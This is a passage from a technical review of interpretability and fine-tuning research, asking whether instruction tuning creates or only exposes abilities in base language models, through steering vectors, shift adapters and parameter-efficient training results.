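|---|---|---|
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
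| Random vectors in place of the trained ones | 77.2% | 60% |
| Trained vectors, with the kind of step chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |

Most of the gain came from the bias vector, which contains no information about when to do anything. Choosing the right kind of step added 6.6 points over choosing at random, which is worthwhile but less than a third of the full hybrid's gain.

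Besides choosing when to steer, the thinking model reads every word the base model writes, picks the kind of step and then picks among the candidate tokens. These choices could pass on information about the answer, even though, as Venhoff and colleagues argue, the 15 vectors alone contain too little information to spell out the answers to hundreds of problems. Each choice among 15 vectors can pass on up to 3.9 bits. The hybrid steered 12% of tokens, so the choices of vector in a 1,000-token solution could pass on up to about 470 bits, before counting the choices among candidate tokens. The answer to a competition problem may take only 10 or 20 bits. In practice, steering towards "check the result" reveals very little about the answer. The choice of token could reveal more, but none of the three reduced versions measures that choice on its own.

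In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues used a base model's activations to compute a vector for backtracking, the habit of stopping to say "Wait" and trying another approach. Adding the vector made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack but not the base model, which lacked the connection between the vector and the behavior. This matches the toy model with two numbers, though a trained vector might still have made the base model backtrack.

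### One vector per layer, trained on rewards

If a thinking model must choose when to apply a vector, a vector that is always on should not improve reasoning much. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one constant vector per layer without using a thinking model.

They used reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model writes several solutions, and each gets a reward of 1 if it gives the correct answer in a marked box and 0 otherwise. Training makes a solution more or less likely according to how far its reward is above or below the average for that problem. If one solution out of four is correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct solution counts as +0.75 and each of the others as −0.25. If all four fail, every difference is zero and the problem has no effect on training.

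The table shows the percentage of problems solved when the training and test problems came from the same dataset. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and MATH contains competition math problems.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
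| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors recovered most of the gain from training all the weights, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH they did better. Sinii and colleagues tried few training settings, so full training may be capable of better results. Vectors trained only on GSM8K also helped on the harder problems in MATH, raising Qwen2.5-1.5B from 1.5% to 48.7%, compared with 40.8% for full training.

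The jump from 0.6% to 73.8% can't be mostly the model learning mathematics. A solution counts only if the answer is in the box, and a base model is unlikely to put it there. Some of the gain must come from the vectors making the model finish its answer in the required form, and the table doesn't separate that part from better reasoning.

Sinii and colleagues take the results as direct evidence that the skills were already in the base model, but only "if we accept the working assumption" that a vector can amplify existing features and cannot create new ones. That assumption is most of what they need to prove, since a large enough set of vectors can store new information. The small size of the vectors is a better reason to accept their conclusion. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors contain 43,008 numbers in total, far too few to hold solutions to problems the model has never seen.

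The vectors fell short in some cases, by five to seven points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the Llama base model. Sinii and colleagues say that LoRA always closes the gap, but in their results it left the Llama base model about three points short on MATH. They attribute LoRA's advantage to finer control, since its effect can depend on the input.

The Llama models also show a limit to what training on rewards could bring out. On MATH, the base model reached 22.1% with vectors and 27.4% with all its weights trained, but the instruction-tuned version scored 32.5% before any of this training. Meta's tuning had evidently helped the model with competition problems in a way that training the base model on rewards alone did not. It may have added a new skill, or brought out one that the base model used too rarely for reward training to reinforce.

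### What the reward-trained vectors change

The follow-up paper *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) examined such vectors again in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in one new model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives average scores over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, tokens drawn at random from the probabilities | 14.3 | 11.7 |
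| Untrained, always taking the most probable token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights trained | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Sinii and colleagues measured the trained models with random sampling, so the first row is the fair baseline. But always taking the most probable token, without any training, provides 36% of the full gain in Qwen and 67% in Llama. Much of Llama's gain from training may therefore come from choosing its most probable tokens more consistently.

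Sinii and colleagues also trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen, the best single layers scored about 40, and the last layer alone scored 29.4. No later layer can process the last-layer vector, so it can only make certain tokens more likely. It mostly made the model begin its solution with the word "To", as in "To solve this problem". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. In Llama, the word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

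The vector at Qwen's second-last layer works mainly through the final feed-forward block. It favours words that lead the model to show more working, such as "calculations" where it would have written "solution", and symbols that begin a Python comment. The vectors at middle layers often helped more, but Sinii and colleagues could not trace their effects to one part of the network.

They then transferred full sets of vectors between related models and scored how much the vectors helped. A score of 1 means the transferred vectors helped as much as the receiving model's own, and 0 means they didn't help at all.

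| Model family | Base model's vectors in the tuned model | Tuned model's vectors in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

Vectors transferred much better from base models to tuned models than from tuned to base. One likely reason is that a base model's vectors have to make it both answer in the right form and reason well, and adding both effects doesn't hurt a tuned model. A tuned model already answers in the right form, so its vectors don't supply that part. If so, instruction tuning and the vectors add some of the same things, and the rest of the improvement relies on mechanisms that both models share.

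The strong result for a constant vector at every layer is also relevant to the hybrid. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, these vectors come within a point of full training, even though they are always on and no thinking model monitors the text. The frozen layers must therefore determine when the model calculates and when it checks. So, at least in this model, the pretrained network could largely time these steps itself once the vectors had changed its general state. The hybrid's bias vector also supports this conclusion.

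### Thirteen trained numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) cut the size of the addition much further. They trained a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters to solve 91% of GSM8K problems by adjusting 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. This 91% is plain accuracy, unlike the hybrid's figure, which is a share of a gap. On harder tests, including MATH500 and the AIME competition, they kept 90% of the improvement while training a thousand times fewer parameters.

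Their method, TinyLoRA, changes the weights, so it isn't steering with a constant vector. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the formula. A standard decomposition approximates a weight matrix W as UΣVᵀ, where V contains the directions that the matrix reads most strongly, U those that it writes to, and Σ the strength of each link between them. TinyLoRA adds

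ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₖPₖ)Vᵀ

Each P is a small, fixed random matrix, and training changes only the numbers v₁ to vₖ. With k = 1, training changes a single number. The addition can only recombine directions that the pretrained matrix already uses heavily, in proportions that the random matrices fix in advance.

Thirteen 16-bit numbers contain 208 bits, enough to store two of the 88-bit cipher keys but not any useful amount of mathematics, so nearly all the skill must have come from pretraining. It is less certain how much reasoning the 13 numbers made available. Qwen2.5 had seen a lot of worked mathematics, and a suitable prompt alone may have been enough to get a good deal of its score.

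The number of parameters needed also depends on the kind of training. Morris and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than training on rewards did to reach the same performance. A plausible reason is that supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every word of somebody else's solutions, including the style, while rewards depend only on whether the answer is correct. So if a small vector trained on example solutions fails to improve a base model's reasoning, the model may still have the skill, and training the same vector on rewards might bring it out. Training on rewards works only if the base model sometimes finds a correct solution, which researchers can check beforehand by sampling many solutions to each problem.

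## Is fine-tuning itself mostly one constant shift?

On multiple-choice questions and similar tasks, adding one constant vector per layer can improve a model as much as LoRA does. Gröger and colleagues showed this in 18 models, including three that had no instruction tuning. They conclude that a pretrained model already has the expertise for most tasks, and that fine-tuning mainly brings it out by shifting every input in the same direction. However, training can also store information in such a vector, so some of the improvement may not come from expertise the model already had.

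### Splitting a LoRA update in two

LoRA adds a matrix ΔW to a weight matrix W, so an activation z produces an extra vector, ΔWz. If μ is the average of z over many inputs, then z = μ + (z − μ), so

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The shared part, ΔWμ, is the same for every input. The varying part, ΔW(z − μ), averages to zero.

Suppose ΔW turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), and two inputs have the activations (3, 1) and (1, 1). LoRA then adds (4, 2) for the first input and (2, 0) for the second. ΔW turns the average activation, (2, 1), into the shared part, (3, 1), which leaves (1, 1) and (−1, −1) as the varying parts. The added vectors have squared lengths of 20 and 4, which average to 12. Of that 12, the shared part contributes 10, or 83%, and the varying parts contribute 2.

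Gröger and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 17 tasks and applied the same split to the change in each layer's activations. The shared part again made up 83% of the change's squared length on average, and the change for a typical input had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with this shared part. Full fine-tuning gave nearly the same figures, 81% and 0.90.

These figures are weaker evidence about training than they seem, because an untrained LoRA adapter with random weights had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with its own shared part on the same tasks. This happens because, as in the example, the activations are more alike than different, and almost any matrix will turn similar inputs into similar outputs.

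### Keeping one part and removing the other

A better test is to run the model with only one of the parts. Gröger and colleagues did this for the 17 tasks and for the nine behaviours on which they compared extracted and trained vectors. The tasks include common-sense questions, medical exams and sorting news by topic. The table shows how much of LoRA's improvement remained.

| Benchmarks | Shared part only | Varying part only |
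|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Four styles of answer | 88% | 33% |
| Three simple operations on the input | 92% | 57% |
| Cipher and lookup table | 74% | 26% |

For the tasks, the two percentages add up to much more than 100%, so each part can partly replace the other. The 61% also depends on how the shared part is defined. Gröger and colleagues estimated it at the last token of the input but subtracted it at every token. When they estimated one shared part for the last token and another for the earlier tokens, and subtracted each only at those positions, 84% of the gain remained. When they estimated a single shared part from all the prompt's tokens, the varying part alone kept 93% of the gain and the shared part alone kept 70%, reversing the earlier order.

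A constant shift is therefore enough for most of the gain on these tasks, but LoRA doesn't depend on it. Gröger and colleagues agree that either the shared part or the rest can produce most of the gain alone. The case for a constant shift is stronger for the styles, where removing the shared part eliminated two thirds of the improvement.

The shared part also kept less of the gain on harder tasks. It kept 97% on text classification, but only 69% on two sets of expert-level questions and 66% on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage.

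A large shared part doesn't guarantee a large effect either. When Gröger and colleagues trained the same matrices without LoRA's low-rank restriction, the shared part grew from about 90% to 95% of the squared length. But on the styles, the shared part alone kept only 69% of the gain, compared with 87% for LoRA.

### Training the shift directly

A shift adapter doesn't require defining the shared part, because training finds the constant vectors directly. Average accuracy over the 17 tasks and 18 models was 0.620 before adaptation, 0.746 with a shift adapter and 0.745 with LoRA. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the LoRA adapter has 9.2 million trained numbers, more than 200 times as many as the shift adapter. Making the LoRA adapter eight times smaller or larger hardly changed its accuracy, so these tasks evidently don't need the extra capacity.

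The two methods also seem to make similar changes. Of the questions that a model got wrong at first and one method fixed, the other method also fixed 82%. If the methods had fixed questions at random, the overlap would have been 51%. Two training runs of the same method overlapped by about as much (82% to 85%). LoRA's shared part had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with the shift adapter's vectors, compared with 0.06 for an untrained LoRA adapter.

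### How much of the gain is answer format?

All 17 tasks ask the model to choose from a fixed set of answers, so some of the gain may come from learning how to give the answer. Gröger and colleagues did not measure this separately, but their results for individual tasks provide some evidence. They retrained the shift adapter for the task-by-task comparison, so its average there differs slightly from 0.746.

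| Task | Before | Shift | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia: sort articles into 14 topics | 0.511 | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| AG News: sort news into four topics | 0.638 | 0.900 | 0.896 | 0.888 |
| CaseHOLD: identify a legal holding | 0.506 | 0.726 | 0.731 | 0.665 |
| HellaSwag: choose a continuation | 0.632 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.775 |
| WinoGrande: common-sense choice between two words | 0.594 | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.673 |
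| MedMCQA: medical entrance exams | 0.508 | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.529 |
| SciQ: school science | 0.893 | 0.915 | 0.916 | 0.904 |
| All 17 tasks | 0.620 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.718 |

The two topic-sorting tasks account for about 35% of the shift adapter's total gain. A language model can surely tell an article about a company from one about a plant, so on these tasks the model probably learned mostly which labels to use and when. The tasks that depend most on facts improved least, by 0.035 for the medical exams and 0.022 for school science.

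Adding a constant to a model's scores can correct its preference for some labels without teaching it anything about the subject. Suppose a model gives a political article 5 points for "World" and 1 for "Sports", and a football report 4 for "World" and 3 for "Sports". It wrongly labels the football report "World". Adding 2 points to "Sports" for every input raises that score to 3 for the political article and 5 for the football report, so the model now labels both correctly.

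A shift adapter raised accuracy by 0.124 on its own task but lowered it by 0.004 on the other 16, so the gain does not come from getting better at multiple-choice questions in general. It also does not come from always choosing the most common answer, because accuracy averaged equally over the possible answers was nearly the same.

Worked examples in the prompt show a model what an answer should look like, so they give another rough estimate of how much of LoRA's gain comes from format. On four of the tasks, four examples raised accuracy by 0.07 on average, and LoRA raised it by 0.17. If the examples conveyed the whole format and nothing else, format would explain about 40% of LoRA's gain on those tasks. But examples can also teach part of the task or confuse the model, so the true share could be lower or higher.

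### Why did full fine-tuning score lower?

Training all the weights gave an average accuracy of only 0.718, below both smaller methods. Full fine-tuning could have reproduced the LoRA model exactly by setting every weight to W + ΔW, so the training procedure must have failed to find a solution as good as LoRA's.

Gröger and colleagues trained for 500 steps, as they did for LoRA, and chose the best of six learning rates for each model and task. They don't explain the lower score. One possible cause is their use of bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, while a typical update at a learning rate of 0.00001 is less than a tenth of that. If the training code kept the weights only in this format, rounding would have erased many small updates. Overfitting could also be the cause. Either way, the 0.718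 score is poor evidence that a constant shift is better than full fine-tuning.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order. It compared several methods with full fine-tuning on six tasks, using four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One constant vector per layer scored 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points below full fine-tuning on average, depending on the model. On grade-school mathematics, where the model usually has to write out its working, the vectors scored 3.6 to 5.4 points lower in three models and matched full fine-tuning in the fourth.

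Their theory also suggests why a constant should not always be enough. Changing an activation from h to h + Δh changes a layer's output by WΔh, and changing the weights changes it by ΔWh. For small changes, steering therefore imitates fine-tuning if

WΔh = ΔWh

The right side of the equation depends on h, so in general Δh must depend on h too. The main adapters that Adila and colleagues propose compute each shift from the current activation, and these adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average. So the equation links fine-tuning to steering in general, not to steering with a constant vector.

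A constant shift can still come close to fine-tuning, because the frozen layers above it respond differently to different inputs. Together, the two studies suggest that it matches fine-tuning when the model only has to select an answer, and performs slightly worse when the model has to work one out.

### Arbitrary tables

Shift adapters also learned the arbitrary cipher and the lookup table, which pairs each first letter with an unrelated word, so their success on other tasks might also come from stored information. Gröger and colleagues reply that the model could already use a table and that training added only the entries. To test this, they trained 24 shift adapters on different tables with the same 50 keys and averaged their vectors, so that what the adapters had in common remained and the individual entries mostly cancelled out. They then froze this average and trained a second set of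 vectors on the entries of a new table.

| Vectors added | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| The average only | An invented entry, 98% of the time |
| The new table's vectors only | Ordinary text |
| The average and a table's vectors | That table's entry, 99% of the time |

The average seems to make the model look something up, and the second set tells it what to find. This supports their reply.

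A shift can hold a modest amount of new content. Shift adapters answered correctly for at most about 200 table entries, and that number eventually fell as the tables grew. By comparison, a rank-1 LoRA adapter could handle 95% of a 500-entry table. Shift adapters could also store facts from a short document. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, they recovered 56% of the benefit of having the document in the prompt.

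Performance on new inputs also helps distinguish what the adapter stored from what the model supplied. Shift adapters trained on only 8 of the table's 26 keys were right 28% of the time for those keys and 0.1% of the time for the rest. When trained on only 8 examples of a style, they achieved 59% of the improvement they showed with 80, even though every test instruction was new. The model must therefore have supplied nearly everything needed for the styles.

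Gröger and colleagues found a way to predict whether a shift adapter would succeed on a rule. They gave four models lists of made-up words and six rules for choosing one of three answers. They first trained a linear classifier to predict the right answer from the unadapted model's activations, then trained a shift adapter on each rule. The table gives the range of accuracies across the four models, where guessing gives 0.33.

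| Rule | Classifier | Shift adapter |
|---|---|---|
| First letter, through an arbitrary table | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Number of words, divided by 3: the remainder | 0.77–0.93 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Number of words, through an arbitrary table | 0.87–0.97 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Number of letters, divided by 3: the remainder | 0.34–0.36 | 0.31–0.35 |
| Number of vowels, divided by 3: the remainder | 0.34–0.40 | 0.36–0.40 |
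| Random answers | 0.33–0.35 | 0.33–0.38 |

The shift adapters learned only rules whose answers were already readable in the activations. They could attach an arbitrary answer to the number of words, but they couldn't make a model count vowels. A large LoRA adapter did somewhat better on the vowel rule, with accuracies of 0.55 and 0.52 in two models, presumably because it could add some of the missing computation.

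This is the best evidence that a constant shift mostly relies on what the model already computes. But a failed shift is still hard to interpret. In another of their experiments, shift adapters could not learn the remainder rule for the number of words, but they learned it well here with 10,000 training examples.

### Models that were never instruction-tuned

Results for base models suggest that instruction tuning is not what makes a constant shift so effective. In the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy on the 17 tasks rose from 0.592 to 0.748 with shift adapters and to 0.743 with LoRA. LoRA's shared part alone kept 85% of the gain in these models, compared with 87% in the 14 instruction-tuned ones.

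The four styles allow a direct comparison of each base model with its tuned version. The table gives LoRA's improvement on a scale from 0 to 1 and how much of that improvement the shared part kept.

| Model | Gain, base | Gain, tuned | Kept, base | Kept, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 91% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.65 | 88% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 87% | 96% |

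The base and tuned models hardly differ. Gemma is especially informative because Xu found that its base models barely responded to an extracted analogy vector. Yet a constant shift learned through training can clearly make the base version of Gemma-2-2B write in French or bullet points. Gröger and colleagues did not test analogies, but their result makes it less likely that Gemma's base models lack connections from internal directions to writing styles in general.

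In most models, LoRA had most of its effect while the model read the input. The adapter kept 83% of its gain when it was switched on only during reading, which includes the choice of the answer's first word, and 12% when it was switched on only while the model wrote the rest. But for the pirate persona in the Llama and Gemma base models, the adapter kept almost none of its gain when it was on only during reading and about 80% when it was on only during writing. With the adapter on only during reading, these models might begin with a pirate's word and then continue in their usual voice. Instruction tuning may therefore help a model keep up a manner of speaking once it has started.

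These three base models are poor examples of training without instructions, since Qwen2.5's pretraining data probably included many questions and answers. Pythia-12B is a better example because its training text predates ChatGPT. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on answers written by a tuned Llama model to make Pythia answer questions in 40 languages, such as Thai, that each have their own non-Latin script. With the adapters, Pythia checkpoints from 170 billion tokens onwards wrote most of their answers in the right script for 32 to 39 of the languages. The test rejected very short or repetitive answers but did not check whether the others made sense. Still, a constant vector can evidently control what language a model writes in even without instruction data in pretraining.

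### When the shift starts to work

The published checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B show when in pretraining a constant shift becomes sufficient. Gröger and colleagues trained adapters on two early checkpoints for their test with 42 non-Latin scripts. The training answers came from the finished instruction-tuned model, because the earlier checkpoint could not write them. The table shows how many scripts the model used in most of its 40 test answers, over three training runs.

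| Method | After 9 billion tokens | After 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 40–42 | 42 |
| LoRA's shared part only | 0 | 37–40 |
| LoRA's varying part only | 0 | 0 |
| Shift adapter | 7–8 | 38–41 |
| Two examples in the prompt | 6–13 | 17–21 |

The change was gradual. In a separate series of runs, shift adapters could produce 22 scripts after 21 billion tokens, 30 after 55 billion and 39 after 84 billion. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model acquired the ability during this period, and that LoRA succeeded earlier by adding what the model still lacked.

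This is close to an experiment that distinguishes exposing from creating, because the behaviour, the examples and the model's architecture stay the same while pretraining advances. But the shift adapter's failure at 9 billion tokens doesn't show that the capacity was missing. In the separate series, two examples in the prompt produced 16 scripts at that checkpoint, while a shift adapter produced only 5 or 6. The model could therefore already write some scripts that the shift didn't bring out. This means the early checkpoint had more capacity than the shift adapters brought out, unless "capacity" means only what a constant vector can bring out, in which case the conclusion is true by definition.

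The 17 tasks follow a similar course, although here LoRA had only a slight lead even at the start.

| Checkpoint | Before adaptation | Shift | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 9 billion | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 105 billion | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 449 billion | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3,896 billion (end of the first stage) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Released base model | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
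| Instruction-tuned model | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, shift adapters could already raise the text classification score from 0.57 to 0.86, but on science questions they did no better than always giving the most common answer until well after 105 billion tokens. So a constant shift helps little on a task until the model has learned something relevant to it in pretraining.

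The last three rows matter most for instruction tuning. Shift adapters had already reached 0.72 accuracy before OLMo 2's developers added FLAN to the training data, and full instruction tuning barely changed accuracy with the adapters. For these tasks, instruction data added very little to what a few trained vectors could elicit.

### A wider target after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning did make the exact choice of vector matter less. For each of ten behaviours, Gröger and colleagues trained three shift adapters from different random starts and tested a grid of 49 combinations of them. They calculated the share of the grid on which the behaviour stayed at least half as strong as at its peak. That share averaged 17% at the end of OLMo 2's first pretraining stage, 40% in the released base model and 78% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training hardly changed it.

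Many more vectors thus work in the tuned model, which may help explain why extracted vectors often steer tuned models better. An extracted vector only approximates the best direction, so it is more likely to work when a wider range of vectors does. If this explanation is right, tuning could make steering easier by widening the range of vectors that work around an existing direction, without creating that direction or connecting it to the output.

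The evidence comes from one model family, and the grids are not strictly comparable because each is built from its own checkpoint's trained vectors. The behaviours also became stronger as the targets widened, so the same change in the model may have caused both.

### Few parameters and random changes to the weights

The idea that fine-tuning needs only a small change is older than most work on steering. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained only a short list of numbers z and used a fixed random projection P to spread it over all the weights:

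θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights. With 200 numbers in z, the language model RoBERTa reached 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. (That is 90% of the score, not of the improvement, and guessing already earns a good part of the score on a yes-or-no question.) They also found that pretraining lowers the number of dimensions a task needs, and that larger models tend to need fewer.

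Low intrinsic dimension fits the view that pretraining supplies most of a skill. It doesn't imply that one constant shift will bring the skill out, because it describes how many parameters were trained, not whether their effect is constant.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) went further and used no gradient training. They made thousands of copies of a pretrained model, each with random noise added to all its weights, kept the copies that did best on some training problems, and had them vote on the answer to each new problem. With 50 copies voting, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning that used the same amount of compute. Among instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, a larger share of the random changes helped in larger models. Most changes that helped on one task made the model worse at others.

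Choosing one random seed out of 5,000 adds only about 12 bits of information, and choosing 50 adds about 400, so nearly all the skill must have come from pretraining, as with TinyLoRA's 13 numbers. It is less certain how much skill the choice brought out, because Gan and Isola attribute the gains partly to better reasoning and partly to better formatting.

Gröger and colleagues suggest that random changes succeed when they happen to move the activations into the region where a task's shift adapter works. They repeated the search with 300 random changes at each of several noise levels. On grade-school mathematics, on average 20% of the 20 most promising versions improved the score on new problems by at least 10 points. On the nine behaviours, the search succeeded for only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour, mostly those where a wide range of vectors worked.

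The agreement is only partial. The successful random changes moved activations in directions with a median cosine similarity of 0.23 to the trained shift's effect, and a shift adapter trained on the answers they produced kept 48% of their improvement. The rest may have depended on changes that vary with the input. The search also found no version of any model that answered in French, as a pirate or as a grumpy critic, although shift adapters produced all three styles.

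## Which experiments could tell exposing from creating?

Researchers would have to test a behaviour in several ways to find out whether instruction tuning exposed or created it, because the result of any single test has more than one explanation. An extracted vector can fail even when the model has the skill, while success with a trained vector can come from something stored in the vector that the model lacks. Even a perfect set of tests on one base model and its tuned version would only show what tuning added. Researchers would also need to control the pretraining data to learn why the base model already had its other behaviours.

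### Two models and two vectors

The basic experiment takes one steering vector from the base model and one from its tuned version, then adds each vector to both models. Comparing the two vectors tests whether tuning created the representation, because a base model that computes nothing useful for the behaviour can't supply a working vector. A vector also works only if the later layers respond to it, so comparing its effect in the two models tests whether tuning created the connection between the representation and the behaviour. Tuning could have created either, both or neither, and each case predicts a different pattern of which vectors work in which models.

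| What tuning created | Base vector in base model | Base vector in tuned model | Tuned vector in base model | Tuned vector in tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Connection only | Fails | Works | Fails | Works |
| Representation only | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Both | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |

Xu steered each model only with its own vector, which gives the results for the outer two columns. If the base vector fails in the base model and the tuned vector works in the tuned model, three of the four rows still fit those results.

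*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* comes closer to the full design, with a task that base models can do. Each prompt shows four statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and then a new one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", for the model to label. The vector is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. To measure how far the vector pushes false statements towards TRUE, the experiment uses

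effect = (after − before) / (1 − before)

where "before" and "after" are the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. If steering moves this difference from −0.6 to 0.8, the effect is 1.4/1.6, or 0.88.

Across six sets of statements, the vector from the Llama-3.1-8B base model had an effect of 0.61 to 0.83 in the base model itself and 0.66 to 0.90 in Meta's tuned version. In the tuned version, its effect was always within 0.04 of the effect of the tuned model's own vector. The paper does not report the tuned vector's effect in the base model, but that result is hardly necessary for a verdict. The base model's own vector already works there, so the base model had both a direction and a connection.

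It is less certain that the direction represents truth. The activations come from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to write its answer, so the vector may do little more than make the model write TRUE next. Reversing the labels in the four examples would test this, because a vector for truth should then make the model write FALSE.

For refusal, the missing result matters more. The same paper used the Llama base model, a version fine-tuned on the Tulu 3 instructions, and Meta's tuned version. The table shows how often each refused when given 100 harmless requests.

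| Vector added | Base model | Tulu version | Meta's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| From the base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| From the Tulu version | Not reported | 100% | 98% |
| From Meta's version | Not reported | Not reported | 100% |

The paper's conclusion that the base model's refusal vector transfers poorly is true of Meta's version, but 85% in the Tulu version is a large effect. With the base vector removed from its activations, the Tulu version still refused 99% of harmful requests. Adding the base vector can evidently make the Tulu version refuse, but the model doesn't need that vector to refuse, so researchers should test both adding and removing a vector.

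Tulu 3 and Meta's version were tuned separately from the same base model, yet the refusal vector from Tulu 3 worked almost perfectly in Meta's version. Both rounds of tuning may have attached refusal to something the base model already computed, or similar training examples may have produced similar directions. If the Tulu vector also made the base model refuse, as the September 2024 experiment found in other model families, the base model's later layers must already have been able to use that direction.

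Some results don't fit any row of the first table. In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers copied single activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one. Copying from the base model into the tuned models almost always changed the answer accordingly, while copying from the tuned models into the base model often failed. The tuned models could apparently still use the old representation of a fact, but had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use. Tuning can therefore create new representations without replacing the old ones.

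Researchers should test every combination with trained vectors as well as extracted ones, because a trained vector may produce the behaviour even when both extracted vectors fail. They also need a vector for something both models can certainly do, such as writing in French. If a trained French vector doesn't transfer either, the two models' activations may have become too different for transfer tests to be informative.

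### Scores a base model can pass

A fair score measures the behaviour without requiring the model to obey a request. One way is to extend the margin that Braun and colleagues used for one-letter answers to two continuations that the researcher has written:

margin = log P(continuation with the behaviour) − log P(continuation without it)

After "A firewall is", the two continuations might be an analogy, "like a guard who checks everyone at the door", and a literal explanation, "a program that checks incoming traffic". One may be more probable because it is shorter or uses more common words, so the experiment should measure how much steering changes the margin, which is the analogy's log probability minus the literal explanation's. If the margin goes from −6 to −2 (in natural logarithms), the analogy has become about 55 (e⁴) times as likely relative to the literal explanation.

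A margin can also register an effect too weak to appear in the text. In Xu's experiment, the best layers for steering the three Gemma base models were 2, 5 and 0, compared with 9, 18 and 16 in the tuned versions. The base models scored so low at every layer that the choice of layer may have been mostly noise, and the experiment could have missed the right one.

The margin tests only the connection to the output, because the researcher supplies the analogy. Testing the skill requires the model to write its own analogies for new concepts. A base model can do this without following a request if the prompt is the opening of an encyclopedia article or textbook chapter. Judges should then rate the fit of the analogy and the coherence of the text separately.

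### How much may the vector add?

Since a large enough vector could store a skill, researchers should measure performance with additions of increasing size. If tuning exposes a skill, a small addition to the base model should produce most of the gain from tuning. If tuning creates the skill, performance should stay low until the addition is large enough to store what the base model lacks.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured such a curve for translation as well as mathematics. A program of 3,992 bits (499 bytes) raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4. They used the same minimal prompts for every checkpoint compared, so different prompts could not explain differences between the curves.

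The same method could work for steering vectors. A vector for Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers, or 57,344 bits at 16 bits each. Rounding every number to one of four values cuts that to 7,168 bits, plus a few for the scale. If the rounded vector still works, that total is an upper limit on the bits needed to produce the behaviour, though fewer might be enough.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead. Training more parameters closes more of the performance gap between the pretrained and fully fine-tuned models, and the share closed follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve across several tasks, model families and sizes. For example, if the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the parameter count, and 100 parameters close half the gap and 10,000 close 95%, then 1,000 would close about 81%. If the pretrained model lacked the skill, closing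 any given share of the gap should take more parameters.

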